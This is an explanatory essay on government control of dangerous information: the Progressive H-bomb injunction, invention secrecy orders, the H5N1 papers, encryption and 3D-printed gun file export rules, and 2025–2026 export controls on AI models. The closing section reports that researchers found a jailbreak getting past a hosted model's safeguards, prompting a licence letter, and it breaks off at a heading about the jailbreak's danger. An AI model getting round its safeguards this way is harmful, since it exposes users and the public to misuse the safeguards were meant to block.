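American courts hardly ever allow a prior restraint, which is an order that stops publication in advance. Mark and Scher explain that the government must show that the speech poses a direct, immediate and irreparable threat. The government had failed to show this in the Pentagon Papers case, but Warren saw two main differences between that case and Morland's. Morland's article described how a weapon worked, whereas the Pentagon Papers described past decisions, and Congress had specifically authorised injunctions in the Atomic Energy Act.

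Much of the argument was about whether the information was secret. Morland's defenders said he had only assembled public facts. The government replied that some of the article was not public, and that putting scattered facts together could itself reveal a secret. Warren did not think the article was a practical guide to building a weapon, writing that "one does not build a hydrogen bomb in the basement." But he thought it might help a medium-sized country build one sooner, and he was unwilling to risk that.

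The case for the injunction weakened over the summer. In May a researcher for the American Civil Liberties Union found reports on similar subjects on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library. Officials had declassified them by mistake. The government withdrew the reports, and Warren kept the injunction in place. In August Charles Hansen, a California computer programmer, wrote a long letter to Senator Charles Percy about what he had worked out for himself, and sent copies to newspapers. The government obtained an order against *The Daily Californian*, a student paper in Berkeley, but on 16 September the *Madison Press Connection* printed the letter.

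The government announced the next day that it would drop its case. *The Progressive* published Morland's article in its November issue, and prosecutors charged nobody. The appeals court had heard arguments three days before the letter appeared but never ruled on whether the injunction was constitutional. By dropping the case, the government avoided a ruling that might have weakened the Act.

The injunction worked as long as there was only one publisher to restrain. It could not bind newspapers that the government had not yet identified, and Hansen had written to several. The lawsuit also helped spread the secret. A freelance journalist's guess about the hydrogen bomb would probably have attracted limited interest if the government had not shown publicly that it considered the guess worth suppressing. For the same reason, the Energy Department tells clearance holders not to confirm or deny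 the accuracy of nuclear information that appears in public.

Since 1979 outsiders have published many books and web pages about how nuclear weapons work, and the government has mostly left them alone. This looks somewhat like toleration, because the Act still covers their work and the department could seek another injunction. However, some of the material is declassified and some is wrong, and officials cannot say publicly which parts are accurate, so an outsider can't tell how much of the government's inaction is toleration.

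### How much the secret protected

The government had already tested how much its secrets mattered for designing the simpler fission bomb, the type it used in 1945. In 1964 the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. It asked David Dobson and David Pipkorn, two physicists with new doctorates who had never worked on weapons, to design a bomb using only public literature. Robert Selden, another young physicist, joined later, and Pipkorn left. When the team wanted to run a test, they described it on paper, and laboratory experts told them what the result would have been.

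By 1967, after roughly three person-years of work, the physicists had a design that the laboratory considered credible, with an expected force similar to that of the Hiroshima bomb. The public literature of the 1960s was evidently enough for a few capable physicists to solve much of the design problem, even though the law still treated their finished design as secret.

But the experiment overstates how easy this would be for a real country in one respect, because the experts' answers spared the team years of testing. It also covered only the fission bomb, so we can't judge from it how well secrecy protected the hydrogen bomb that Morland wrote about. The team didn't have to build anything or obtain the plutonium or highly enriched uranium that a bomb needs.

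Obtaining that material has usually been the hardest part. A country needs large, specialised plants to make it, and inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency monitor civilian stocks in most of the world. Iraq employed thousands of people in its weapons programme before the 1991 Gulf War but never made enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb. Mark and Scher note that the foundational science was never secret and that the weapons also required infrastructure. They add that nine countries have nuclear weapons and that there are no widely publicised reports of any in private hands. They say only that the Act's contribution "may be indirect".

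The aftermath of the *Progressive* case also suggests that a lack of information was not the main thing keeping countries from building hydrogen bombs. Five countries had them before the article appeared, and only India and North Korea have publicly claimed to have tested one since. This is weak evidence, though, because many countries never wanted such a weapon, and neither Morland nor Hansen supplied anything close to a full engineering design.

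Secrecy was still useful, because some of the most valuable secrets concern how to make fissile material. In the 1970s Abdul Qadeer Khan worked for a Dutch engineering firm that supplied a uranium enrichment consortium, and he took centrifuge designs home to Pakistan. Pakistan built a bomb programme on them, and his network later sold the technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. Khan was an insider, and his leak did far more damage than Morland's article. Secrecy about enrichment is therefore hard to separate from control over uranium, because leaked enrichment designs make that control easier to evade.

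### Secrecy orders on inventions

The Invention Secrecy Act of 1951 applies source control to inventors who apply for patents. A patent application must explain an invention well enough for a skilled person to make it, and the Patent Office normally publishes that explanation. *Dubiously Constitutional, Partially Obsolete* (Nestor, 2026) describes how the office first screens applications against a list of sensitive subjects. The office then sends possible matches to the relevant agency, such as the Navy or the Energy Department. If the head of that agency decides that disclosure would harm national security, the patent commissioner must issue a secrecy order (Federal Register, 2025).

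Some secrecy orders on inventions restrict only exports and allow disclosure for legitimate business, while others forbid all disclosure and require secure storage, as the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy* explains. An inventor who breaks an order can be fined or imprisoned and can lose the patent. Orders last a year, but the government can keep renewing them.

The number of invention secrecy orders in force has risen from 5,680 in 2016 (Federation of American Scientists, 2016) to 6,543 at the end of fiscal year 2025. The figures below for 2020 to 2024 are Patent Office data reproduced in the Federation of American Scientists' *Invention Secrecy Activity*. The 2025 figures come from a weaker source, an anonymous web article titled *National Security and the Suppression of Invention*. Its numbers are consistent with the official total for 2024, and the video *Your patent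 sucks* repeats two of them.

| Fiscal year | New orders | New orders on private inventors | Orders rescinded | In force at year's end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 45 | 21 | 8 | 5,915 |
| 2021 | 61 | 29 | 0 | 5,976 |
| 2022 | 87 | 1 | 6 | 6,057 |
| 2023 | 125 | 25 | 27 | 6,155 |
| 2024 | 356 | 0 | 40 | 6,471 |
| 2025 | 102 | 18 | 30 | 6,543 |

About 12% of the new orders over these six years applied to private inventors, though the share was almost half in 2020 and 2021. Most of the others covered inventions that the government had made or paid for, so the people under those orders usually had a contract or employer that already required secrecy.

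The private inventors come under the same obligations as insiders without warning. The current list of sensitive subjects is classified. The latest public version dates from 1971 and includes solar generators and inflatable boats as well as chemical weapons. Inventors can ask for compensation, but Nestor quotes a 1980 congressional finding that this right was "more illusory than real". Two inventors sued the Air Force in 2014 and settled for $63,000 in 2015. Nestor thinks the orders may be unconstitutional prior restraints, but courts have hardly considered the question because few private inventors receive them and fewer sue.

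Patent secrecy orders are easy to enforce on applicants because inventors identify themselves to the government and describe the invention in detail. But the government has little power over anyone who doesn't apply for a patent or who publishes first. American patent law lets inventors disclose an invention up to a year before filing, so a secrecy order may come too late. Nestor argues that changes to patent law in 2013 widened this gap, especially for disclosures abroad.

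### The H5N1 flu papers

The bird flu virus H5N1 has killed about half of the people known to have caught it, but it rarely spreads between humans. In September 2011 Ron Fouchier of the Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam told a conference in Malta that his team had produced a version that could spread through the air between ferrets, which scientists use as a model for human flu. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin had a related result. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both researchers, and they had submitted papers to *Science* and *Nature*.

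The American government asked its National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity to review the papers. In December 2011 the board recommended that the journals publish the main conclusions without the details that would let others repeat the work. Some critics called this censorship, and others objected to publishing anything. The board could only advise, but both journals agreed to wait while officials looked for a way to share the full papers with scientists who needed them. In January 2012 Fouchier, Kawaoka and other flu researchers announced a voluntary pause on such experiments that lasted about a year.

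Officials never found a workable way to share the details selectively. They would have had to decide which scientists in which countries could see them, and trust them all to keep the details secret. In February, participants at a World Health Organization meeting favoured eventual publication in full. The board reviewed revised versions of the papers and new information, including evidence that Fouchier's virus was less deadly to ferrets than early reports had implied. On 30 March it voted unanimously to support publishing Kawaoka's paper and 12 to 6 to support publishing Fouchier's. Michael Osterholm, one of the dissenters, complained that the NIH had arranged the board's meeting to favour publication.

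Fouchier still needed permission from his own government. Dutch officials had no law that let them forbid publication outright, so they used an EU regulation on exports that could help spread nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. They treated sending the manuscript to *Science*, an American journal, as an export. Fouchier risked up to six years in prison and a fine of $102,000 if he sent it without a licence, according to Arms Control Law's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research* (2015). He applied under protest and received the licence in late April. *Nature* published Kawaoka's paper on 2 May and *Science* published Fouchier's on 22 June, as the European Society for Virology (2015) records.

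Erasmus went to court to argue that Fouchier had never needed a licence. The regulation exempts basic research, and Fouchier said his work qualified, although he had also described it as a way to prevent bird flu. In September 2013 a court in Haarlem sided with the government. CIDRAP News' *Dutch court affirms limit on publishing H5N1 findings* reports that the court read the exemptions strictly and held that scientists may not decide whether their own work is basic research.

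In the summer of 2015 an appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that judgment on procedural grounds. Erasmus already had its licence and nothing left to gain, so the lower court should not have heard the case. The Dutch government considered its approach vindicated. Koos van der Bruggen, a Dutch biosecurity researcher, told Arms Control Law that most people assumed scientists still had to apply. A researcher who wanted a ruling would have to refuse to apply, or challenge a refused licence in court. Few scientists would want to delay their own paper to get a ruling, so the government kept a power that no higher court had approved.

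### What gave officials leverage over virus research

Much of the American government's influence came from funding the research. The NIH knew about both projects because it had paid for them, and the researchers expected to need more grants. But under a 1985 presidential directive, the government is supposed to leave federally funded basic research unrestricted unless it classifies the work. Classifying the flu papers would have been awkward, since university laboratories had done the research openly and Fouchier's laboratory was outside the United States.

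The journals had leverage because publishing a result in *Science* helps a virologist's career more than posting it on a personal website. This gave two editors great influence over the timing of publication, but only while they and the researchers were willing to cooperate. American law did not stop researchers from publishing their findings online.

Of these tools, only the Dutch licence requirement could send a violator to prison, and it applied only if the paper crossed a border. The European Society for Virology said it was unclear whether Fouchier would have needed permission to publish in a European journal. Van der Bruggen thought that publishing in a Dutch journal would formally require no licence, even though readers abroad could see the article within minutes. Conference talks were even harder to control. Fouchier stopped discussing the disputed details, but he had already announced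 his first results in Malta.

American officials later began to intervene earlier, when scientists apply for funding. From 2014 to 2017 the government paused funding for certain experiments that could make flu and some coronaviruses more dangerous. In May 2025 President Trump ordered stricter grant terms under which an institution that breaks the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years. Companies that pay for their own experiments don't depend on these grants, and the order also directed officials to propose a way to govern that research.

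## Retreat from bans on encryption software and gun files

The American government treated encryption software as an export long before Dutch officials did the same with Ron Fouchier's bird flu paper, and in 2013 it extended this treatment to computer files for printing guns. It dropped most of the encryption controls in 2000. When it tried to drop its controls on gun files in 2018, a group of states sued to stop it, and several states have passed their own laws.

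### How posting software became an export

Encryption scrambles a message so that only someone with the right key can read it. Its main users were long governments and armies, and in the 1950s the United States added encryption to its munitions list, along with tanks and missiles. The State Department later applied the listing to software. Exporters of listed items needed a licence, and the department consulted the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications and so benefited if foreigners used weak encryption. A wilful violation carried up to ten years in prison.

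The rules defined exports so broadly that a person could export technical data by showing it to a foreigner in an American office. The internet greatly widened the effect of this definition, because people abroad can copy any file on a public American server. When the Commerce Department took over most encryption controls at the end of 1996, it explicitly defined putting encryption software online as an export unless the person took adequate precautions against foreign downloads.

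Americans could still use any encryption within the country and share it with each other. The law did not ban publication itself, but a programmer who wanted to post code for other Americans had to keep everyone else from accessing it.

### PGP and the printed book

In June 1991 Phil Zimmermann, a programmer in Colorado, released PGP ("Pretty Good Privacy"), a free program for encrypting email. He was worried about a Senate bill that urged communications companies to give the government access to readable messages. An acquaintance uploaded PGP to American bulletin boards and internet discussion groups, and it soon spread abroad.

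Customs investigators began looking into Zimmermann in 1993. To convict him, prosecutors would have had to prove that he had wilfully exported PGP, although somebody else had uploaded it and foreigners had downloaded it. In January 1996 the US Attorney's office in northern California closed the investigation without filing charges or giving an explanation. By then people around the world were using PGP, and a conviction would not have changed that.

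Books offered a legal way around the ban because officials did not control printed matter. MIT Press published PGP's source code as a book in 1995. Two years later, volunteers in Europe scanned thousands of printed pages containing a newer version, corrected the errors and posted a working program, which the law forbade Americans to do.

### Three lawsuits over source code

Philip Karn, an engineer, challenged this distinction. In 1994 he asked the State Department about exporting *Applied Cryptography*, a textbook with source code printed at the back. Officials said he could export the book, but they classified a disk containing the same code as a munition. Karn sued and lost in March 1996. The judge assumed for the sake of argument that the code was speech, but held that the government was regulating it because of what it could do on a computer, regardless of any ideas it expressed. An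 appeals court sent the case back after the export controls moved to the Commerce Department, and the government loosened them in 2000 before any final ruling.

Daniel Bernstein, a doctoral student at Berkeley, wrote an encryption program called Snuffle. In June 1992 he sent the State Department the source code and papers explaining it, according to IT Law Wiki's *Bernstein v. Dept. of Justice*. He asked whether he needed a licence to publish Snuffle on paper or as a program, and the government replied that it was a munition (Quimbee's *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*). Bernstein sued in 1995 with help from the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group.

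He won before a district judge, and in May 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled for him two to one. The panel objected mainly that officials had too much freedom to refuse a licence, with no firm deadline and no court review, which made the scheme a prior restraint on speech.

The victory had less legal effect than its fame suggests. Chief Judge Procter Hug's order in *Bernstein v. U.S. Dept. of Justice* (1999) withdrew the panel's opinion on 30 September 1999 so that a larger group of Ninth Circuit judges could rehear the case. The government had asked for the rehearing, according to EFF's *Press Releases* (1999), but it never took place because the rules changed first.

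Peter Junger, a law professor in Ohio, wanted to post encryption programs on his website for teaching. He lost his challenge to the export rules in 1998 but won on appeal in April 2000, when the Sixth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects source code. It left the lower court to decide whether the rules were constitutional despite that protection. By then the government had dropped most of them.

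### Why the government gave way in 2000

The White House announced looser export rules for encryption on 16 September 1999 and published them the following January. Companies could now sell retail encryption products of any strength to most of the world after a single technical review. Anyone could post free source code after emailing the government its web address.

No court had forced the government to change the rules for everyone. It announced the new policy four months after losing in *Bernstein*, but it had won against Karn and was still fighting Bernstein after the announcement. The lawsuits probably had the most influence on the treatment of free source code, because Bernstein and Junger wanted to publish it and software companies had less to gain from it.

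Commercial pressure explains more of the timing and content of the changes. American companies could export encryption with 40-bit keys fairly easily, but a 40-bit key has only about 1.1 trillion possible values. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message from an export version of the Netscape browser in about eight days by trying keys on a network of computers. Banks and online shops needed stronger encryption. The government allowed exports with 56-bit keys from the end of 1996 if companies promised to develop ways for officials to recover users' keys, and it relaxed the rules for banks and some other businesses in 1998. That year, EFF built a machine for less than $250,000 that found a 56-bit key in under three days.

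By 1999 a majority of the House of Representatives had sponsored a bill to remove most of the controls. If the administration did nothing, it risked letting Congress set the policy.

The availability of foreign encryption products strengthened the companies' case against the ban. Researchers at George Washington University counted 805 encryption products from 35 other countries in 1999. An Australian programmer had written one of the most widely used free libraries for securing web traffic. If a foreign bank could buy strong encryption from a German firm, the ban cost an American firm a sale without making the bank's messages any easier for the NSA to read.

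However, foreign encryption had been available for years before the government relaxed its controls. As late as December 1998, American diplomats persuaded 32 other countries to control mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits. Foreign supply seems to have mattered mainly because powerful companies could point to the business they were losing. Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker's *Mind the Gap* (2024) attributes the liberalisation to "a decades-long debate", which fits this gradual retreat better than a single defeat in court.

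### What remained and what the controls had delayed

Encryption stayed on the Commerce Department's export list. Companies still needed licences to sell to embargoed countries and for many sales to foreign governments, and they had to submit some products for review. Commerce has since eased these requirements, and in 2021 it stopped requiring email notice for most free source code that uses standard encryption methods. The broad ban became a licence scheme in which most applicants could export without much trouble.

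Before 2000 the controls held back mass-market products far more than free software. Netscape offered a browser with 128-bit encryption to Americans and a 40-bit version to everyone else. Many Americans used the weak version too, because downloading the strong one required extra checks. For ordinary foreign users of the main American browsers, the ban delayed strong encryption by about five years, from the arrival of secure browsing in the mid-1990s until 2000, though anyone willing to install PGP could have had strong encryption throughout that period.

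The government achieved this delay without convicting Zimmermann or any other well-known publisher of free encryption software. A company with offices, customers and other products to export had strong reasons to apply for a licence and accept the decision. The NSA could therefore influence the default security of millions of people by controlling a small number of firms.

Many websites and most email services lacked good encryption for years after 2000, so export rules were not the only cause of insecure communications. But the weak encryption made to comply with those rules caused problems long after the ban ended. In 2015 researchers showed that attackers could trick many web servers and browsers into using the "export-grade" keys of the 1990s, because programmers had never removed support for them.

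### The federal government and the printed gun

The State Department's arms-export rules also covered technical data about firearms. In May 2013 Defense Distributed, a Texas company run by the gun-rights activist Cody Wilson, posted files for the Liberator, a single-shot, 3D-printable plastic pistol. Users downloaded them more than 100,000 times in about two days. The department then told the company in a letter that posting the files might have been an unlicensed export, and that the company should take them down until officials had decided whether it was.

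Wilson complied, but other people had already put copies on file-sharing sites. The letter stopped the original publisher without recovering the files.

Defense Distributed sued in 2015. In September 2016 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, refused by two to one to lift the restriction while the case continued. The majority reasoned that foreigners would permanently keep copies of any files posted during the case, even if the company later lost, while waiting would harm the company only temporarily if it won. The majority did not decide whether the files were protected speech. The dissenting judge called the restriction an unjustified prior restraint. The Supreme Court declined to take the case, as Certpool's *Defense Distributed, et al. v. Department of State, et al* records.

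The government settled in the summer of 2018, although it had won every important ruling in the case. It agreed to let the company publish the files and to pay nearly $40,000 towards its legal costs. The Trump administration was friendlier to gun owners than Obama's, and officials said the files no longer needed military export controls.

The company posted its files on 27 July. Four days later, after Washington and other states sued, a federal judge in Seattle blocked the settlement's permission to publish them. The states argued that the State Department had changed its policy without properly explaining why or notifying Congress, so they did not have to prove that the files were unprotected speech. In November 2019 the judge struck the change down as arbitrary.

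In 2020 the administration moved most ordinary firearms and their related files from the State Department's rules to the Commerce Department's looser ones. Commerce kept control of a narrower class of files, those posted online in a form that a printer or milling machine can use to make a frame or receiver, the part that American law regulates as the gun itself. States sued again and won a temporary order, but the Ninth Circuit lifted it in April 2021 because Congress had barred courts from reviewing such decisions. Federal control of the files survived in a weaker form, still aimed at foreigners.

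### New Jersey's criminal ban

New Jersey was more worried about its own residents. In July 2018 its attorney general threatened to sue Defense Distributed unless it stopped publishing printable-gun files for people in the state. The company took the files offline and spent several months mailing USB drives and memory cards to customers instead, according to the Third Circuit's ruling in *Defense Distributed v. Attorney General of New Jersey* (Krause, 2026).

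That November the state made it a crime to distribute such files to anyone in New Jersey who is not a registered or licensed gun manufacturer. The ban covers digital models and similar instructions that "may be used to program" a 3D printer to make a gun or certain parts, even if the distributor gives them away. Violating it is a second-degree crime, which usually means five to ten years in prison. The ban is broad because the state does not have to prove that the distributor wanted anyone to be hurt, but it is narrower than a ban on all information about making guns. Krause noted that it would not cover files about gun law or the history of the Liberator.

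The law has changed how at least one publisher behaves. Defense Distributed resumed online distribution in 2020, but it screens visitors and turns away everyone outside the United States and anyone in New Jersey without a federal firearms licence. The company's *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Blackman and Flores, 2026) claims "millions of downloads" from its earlier releases, and the screening cannot control those copies.

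The company's lawsuit took more than seven years to produce an appeals ruling on the New Jersey law, and the ban stayed in force during that time. Much of that time was spent on a dispute over which court should hear the case. A Texas judge transferred the claims to New Jersey in 2021, the Fifth Circuit held in 2022 that he should not have, and the New Jersey court refused to send them back.

On 12 February 2026 the Third Circuit upheld the dismissal of the case. It rejected the argument that the law was too vague. It also held that the plaintiffs could not raise a Second Amendment claim, because they had not alleged that the law had stopped anyone from printing a gun. The speech claim failed because their complaint did not explain what the files were and how people used them. The company had declined a chance to add these details, so the ruling leaves open whether its gun files are speech.

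Defense Distributed asked the Supreme Court to take the case in August. New Jersey at first chose not to respond, but it filed a response on 25 November after the Court requested one, according to the docket for *Defense Distributed, et al., Petitioners v. Jennifer Davenport* (2026). The docket did not yet list a decision.

### The state laws of 2026

In 2019, Washington banned sending printable gun files to people barred from owning guns, according to a trade magazine article (Albright, 2019). Its legislature went further in March 2026 with *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2320* (Washington State Legislature, 2026). The bill's definition of forbidden code resembles New Jersey's but also covers files for computer-controlled milling machines and for unfinished frames and receivers. The National Rifle Association's lobbying arm, NRA-ILA (2026), objects that the law prohibits private individuals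 from even possessing such files. Everytown's *Washington governor signs landmark bill* (2026) argues that printing guns lets minors and others barred from owning them avoid background checks.

New York's governor signed measures against 3D-printed guns on 27 May, as part of the state budget (PoliticsNY's *Hochul signs bills aimed at improving public safety*, 2026). The measures cover instructions as well as parts. A law review article, *"Blueprint Blocking" is New York's New Battleground Against Ghost Guns*, points out that restricting instructions raises a free speech question the Supreme Court did not address when it upheld federal rules on gun kits in *Bondi v. VanDerStok* (2025).

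California has tried to require 3D printers to block the printing of guns. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *AB 2047 (Bauer-Kahan)* (2026) analysed a version of the bill in June that would have banned the sale of printers that lacked blocking technology or were not on a state list. The version that Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 26 September restricts sales only if ASTM International, a standards body, publishes a suitable standard. The state must then decide whether the standard shows that blocking is feasible, write detailed requirements and wait another year. *California Signs 3D Printer Gun-Blocking Bill Into Law* (2026) explains that officials can stop checking for a standard if none appears by July 2029, so the sales restriction may never take effect.

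California officials are also using civil lawsuits. In February 2026 the state and San Francisco sued Gatalog, an online library whose files can produce more than 150 guns and accessories. In October San Diego County sued Polymaker, which makes plastic filament for 3D printers, for allegedly marketing it to people who make illegal guns. The Los Angeles Times' *New California ghost gun lawsuit takes aim at company* (2026) describes both suits. A filament maker is easier to find than an anonymous designer, but most of its customers presumably print things other than guns, so the county's case depends heavily on proving what the company meant its product for.

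The need for these laws is hard to judge from the number of untraceable guns, because that number includes guns made from mail-order kits, which banning files would do little about. The San Francisco complaint says that California police recover about 11,000 homemade "ghost guns" and automatic conversion devices a year, compared with roughly two dozen a decade ago. Nobody knows how many of these were printed, but police officials told the Los Angeles Times that guns made from kits were far more common.

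Courts have also ruled against restrictions on physical gun parts. TechSpot's *Judge says ATF cannot decide when a piece of 3D-printed plastic legally* (2026) reports that in August 2026 a federal judge in Texas permanently barred the government from enforcing parts of its rule on unfinished guns against Defense Distributed and members of a gun-rights group. In September, a judge in Delaware ruled against that state's ban on unfinished frames and receivers (Daily Caller News Foundation's *Gun-Rights Group Asks Judge To Stick With Ruling*). If such rulings stand, states may put more effort into controlling files and printers.

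### When courts treat code as speech

American courts have asked two questions about restrictions on code. The first is whether the First Amendment covers the code at all. If it does, the court must still decide whether the government has a good enough reason to restrict it. People often summarise the encryption cases as having established that "code is speech", but that answers only the first question.

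Judges also distinguish source code, which programmers write and can read, from object code, the version that a computer runs. The main rulings take different approaches:

| Case | Code | When is it speech? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bernstein* (1999, withdrawn) | Encryption source code | When people in the field use it to express ideas | Licensing rule struck down |
| *Junger* (2000) | Encryption source code | Always, because programmers exchange ideas in it | Sent back to weigh the government's reasons |
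| *Corley* (2001) | DVD-unlocking program | When it conveys information to another programmer | Restriction upheld |
| *Defense Distributed* (2026) | Printable gun files | When the challenger shows an expressive use | Challenge dismissed |

*Junger* compared source code to a musical score, which most people cannot read but musicians use to communicate. Krause rejected the analogy because playing music is always expressive, whereas code can make a machine do something without conveying an idea. She cited the legal scholar Orin Kerr, who observed that kicking someone in the shins communicates the idea of doing so, but that nobody has a constitutional right to do it.

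Under her test, a court looks at the technical form of the code, how people use it, who is communicating with whom, its purpose and what it communicates. An algorithm that a cryptographer publishes for colleagues to criticise should pass easily, while a gun file that a buyer sends straight to a printer without looking at it is much less likely to pass. Many gun files fall between these two cases, because a hobbyist may study and alter a design before printing it.

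Blackman and Flores argue that the court considered function too early. In their view, a file that communicates technical information is covered, and its use in making a gun matters only when a court weighs the state's reasons for restricting it. They say the files do not run by themselves and are "mere information stores". This description is reasonable for a design file but less persuasive for a ready-to-print one, since the user may do little more than press a button.

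If the First Amendment covers all source code, the government must produce evidence to justify every restriction on it. Under the Third Circuit's approach, the publisher must first show that the code expresses something, and the government may never have to justify its law. *Is Code Protected Speech?* (2026), a law journal article, calls the decision "A New Test and a New Obstacle". Bloomberg Law's *Ghost Gun Coding-as-Speech Loss Holds Line on Tech Regulation* (2026) sees the decision as more favorable to technology companies, because the court accepted that some code is covered.

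Even if gun files are speech, New Jersey could win, as the film studios did in *Corley*. Courts usually apply "intermediate scrutiny" to laws aimed at what code does. Such a law must serve an important interest unrelated to suppressing ideas and must not restrict much more speech than necessary. New Jersey's law also avoids the defect that troubled the *Bernstein* panel, since publishers do not need an official to approve each file first. But it punishes distribution with prison, and a court might find that too broad if a narrower law would work.

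### Why only one ban was largely abandoned

Printable gun files spread as easily as PGP, and both were available abroad before officials acted. Uncontrollable copying therefore cannot explain why only the encryption ban ended.

Commercial demand is a better explanation. Banks, browser makers and online shops all needed strong encryption, so the controls imposed large costs on companies with lobbyists and allies in both parties. Few important businesses need to give printable gun designs to unlicensed strangers. But many industries use 3D printers, and when California proposed regulating them, Hollywood prop makers and others objected. The legislature then weakened the bill considerably. This resembles what happened with encryption, although one bill is limited evidence.

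The division of power between the federal government and the states also matters. Encryption controls protected the federal government's ability to spy abroad, and states had no similar interest when it stopped enforcing most of those controls. States do have an interest in preventing gun crime, and they have long regulated guns. Export law restricts what foreigners receive, so it was poorly suited to New Jersey's aim of stopping its own residents from printing guns. When federal policy became friendlier to gun owners, states that disagreed could pass their own laws.

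A state ban is harder to enforce than a federal one in some respects. New Jersey's law works against Defense Distributed because the company is identifiable and checks where its customers are. An anonymous website may not check. A New Jersey resident can also get the files from a friend in Pennsylvania, and although the friend would be breaking the law, the police would probably never notice.

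## Export controls on AI models in 2025 and 2026

Export law had been the American government's main tool against encryption software, and in January 2025 the government extended it to AI models with a general rule on model weights. The government later abandoned that rule without enforcing it, but in June 2026 it used a single letter to take two leading models offline for more than two weeks. China proposed its own controls that October, and a month later the United States moved to restrict the chips that Chinese developers rent abroad.

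### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the export rules for civilian technology that also has military uses. Five days before President Biden left office, BIS published the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), usually called the AI Diffusion Rule, which put the weights of some AI models on its control list for the first time. The rule required a licence to send such weights, or advanced AI chips, to any user in any country. BIS relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018. It reasoned that every copy of a model's weights stored abroad, even in an allied country, increased the risk of theft or diversion to an adversary.

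The rule covered only closed models (those whose developers keep the weights private) that took more than 10^26 computational operations to train, according to the law firm Faegre Drinker. BIS would normally refuse a licence to export the weights to countries outside a short list of allies. It also claimed authority over weights that foreigners had trained abroad using data centres built around American chips.

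The rule exempted published weights, as Akin Gump's *BIS Issues New Framework for AI Diffusion* explains. A developer could therefore need a licence to copy its weights to a guarded data centre in India, but not to post them publicly online. The encryption rules of the 1990s, by contrast, had treated posting as an export. The exemption mattered little at first, because no published model had reached the threshold. It would have mattered more later, because the rule also exempted any closed model weaker than the best published one. A single powerful open release, even from China, could therefore have freed many American models from control.

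Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May, the Bureau of Industry and Security announced that its head, Jeffrey Kessler, had told enforcement officials not to enforce the rule. The bureau said the rule would have stifled innovation and harmed relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. It promised to formally rescind the rule later.

That took another 18 months, during which the rule stayed in the Code of Federal Regulations. In May 2026 the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the executive branch for Congress, concluded in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the press release announcing the change was itself a rule, which BIS should have submitted to Congress. The law firm Pillsbury advised exporters that the Diffusion Rule was still legally in effect and that they should keep checking their transactions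 against it. The government has five years to bring a case under the export statute, so an unlicensed shipment in June 2025 could in theory lead to penalties until June 2030.

This was toleration by Holland's tests. BIS could easily have identified the few companies with models above the threshold but preferred not to act. It could also have resumed enforcement without writing a new rule or giving notice, as National Law Review pointed out in July 2026. Nobody outside the companies knows how many violations BIS tolerated, because a company that had sent covered weights abroad without permission had no reason to disclose it.

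BIS released the formal rescission on 15 November 2026, as part of a new rule on chips. According to WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026), the rule takes effect when the Federal Register publishes it, which had not happened by 18 November.

### The letter that shut down Fable and Mythos

On 9 June 2026 the AI company Anthropic released two hosted versions of the same underlying model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was for the general public. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and Anthropic gave it only to a small group of partners who use it to find and fix software flaws.

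| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 9 June | Anthropic releases both models |
| 12 June | Commerce requires a licence for foreign users, and Anthropic shuts off both models for everyone |
| 23 June | Legion LegalTech, a customer with staff in Canada, sues the government |
| 26 June | Commerce lets a list of approved organisations use Mythos 5 |
| 30 June | Commerce withdraws the licence requirement for both models |
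| 1 July | Fable 5 returns worldwide |

The dispute began when researchers at Amazon found a "jailbreak", a way of wording requests that gets past a model's safeguards. On the evening of Friday 12 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026), a Bloomberg story reprinted by News Times, quotes the letter's main sentence, which required Anthropic to get a licence before exporting or transferring either model to any destination, or to any "foreign person" anywhere. The letter threatened civil and criminal penalties.

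Lutnick cited two legal powers, as the law firm Mayer Brown explains on Mondaq. One lets Commerce impose interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. The other lets BIS tell a company it needs a licence because an item might be diverted to military intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia. Lutnick wrote that officials feared such diversion, according to a Reuters story in the Miami Herald, *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He did not explain what those users would do with the models.

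Lawyers call this an "is informed" letter. It takes effect immediately, without public notice or comment, and the government does not publish it. BIS had used one in April 2025 to stop Nvidia from selling its H20 chips to China without a licence, and the public learned of it from Nvidia's securities filing. Such letters usually concern sales to particular buyers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, the breadth of this one was unprecedented.

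Anthropic shut out everyone because the order depended on nationality. Blocking foreign internet addresses would not have been enough, since a Canadian visiting Chicago counted as a foreign person and an American in Paris did not. Anthropic had about 90 minutes to comply, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says it had no reliable way to check nationality in real time. Americans therefore lost a service the government had not forbidden them to use. This was over-compliance, though it is hard to see what else the company could have done that evening. Another law firm article on Mondaq reports that Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy so that it may collect data on citizenship and nationality. This might let it respond more narrowly to a second order.

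The order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees, some of whom might have been needed to fix the jailbreak. *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* (Graylin and Rosenwasser 2026) argues that such a ban bars most engineers at American laboratories from accessing their own models. The argument relies on an estimate that up to 70% of technical staff at the leading laboratories are foreign-born. This estimate probably overstates the effect, because many people born abroad are now citizens or permanent residents, whom the order did not cover.

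### How dangerous the jailbreak was

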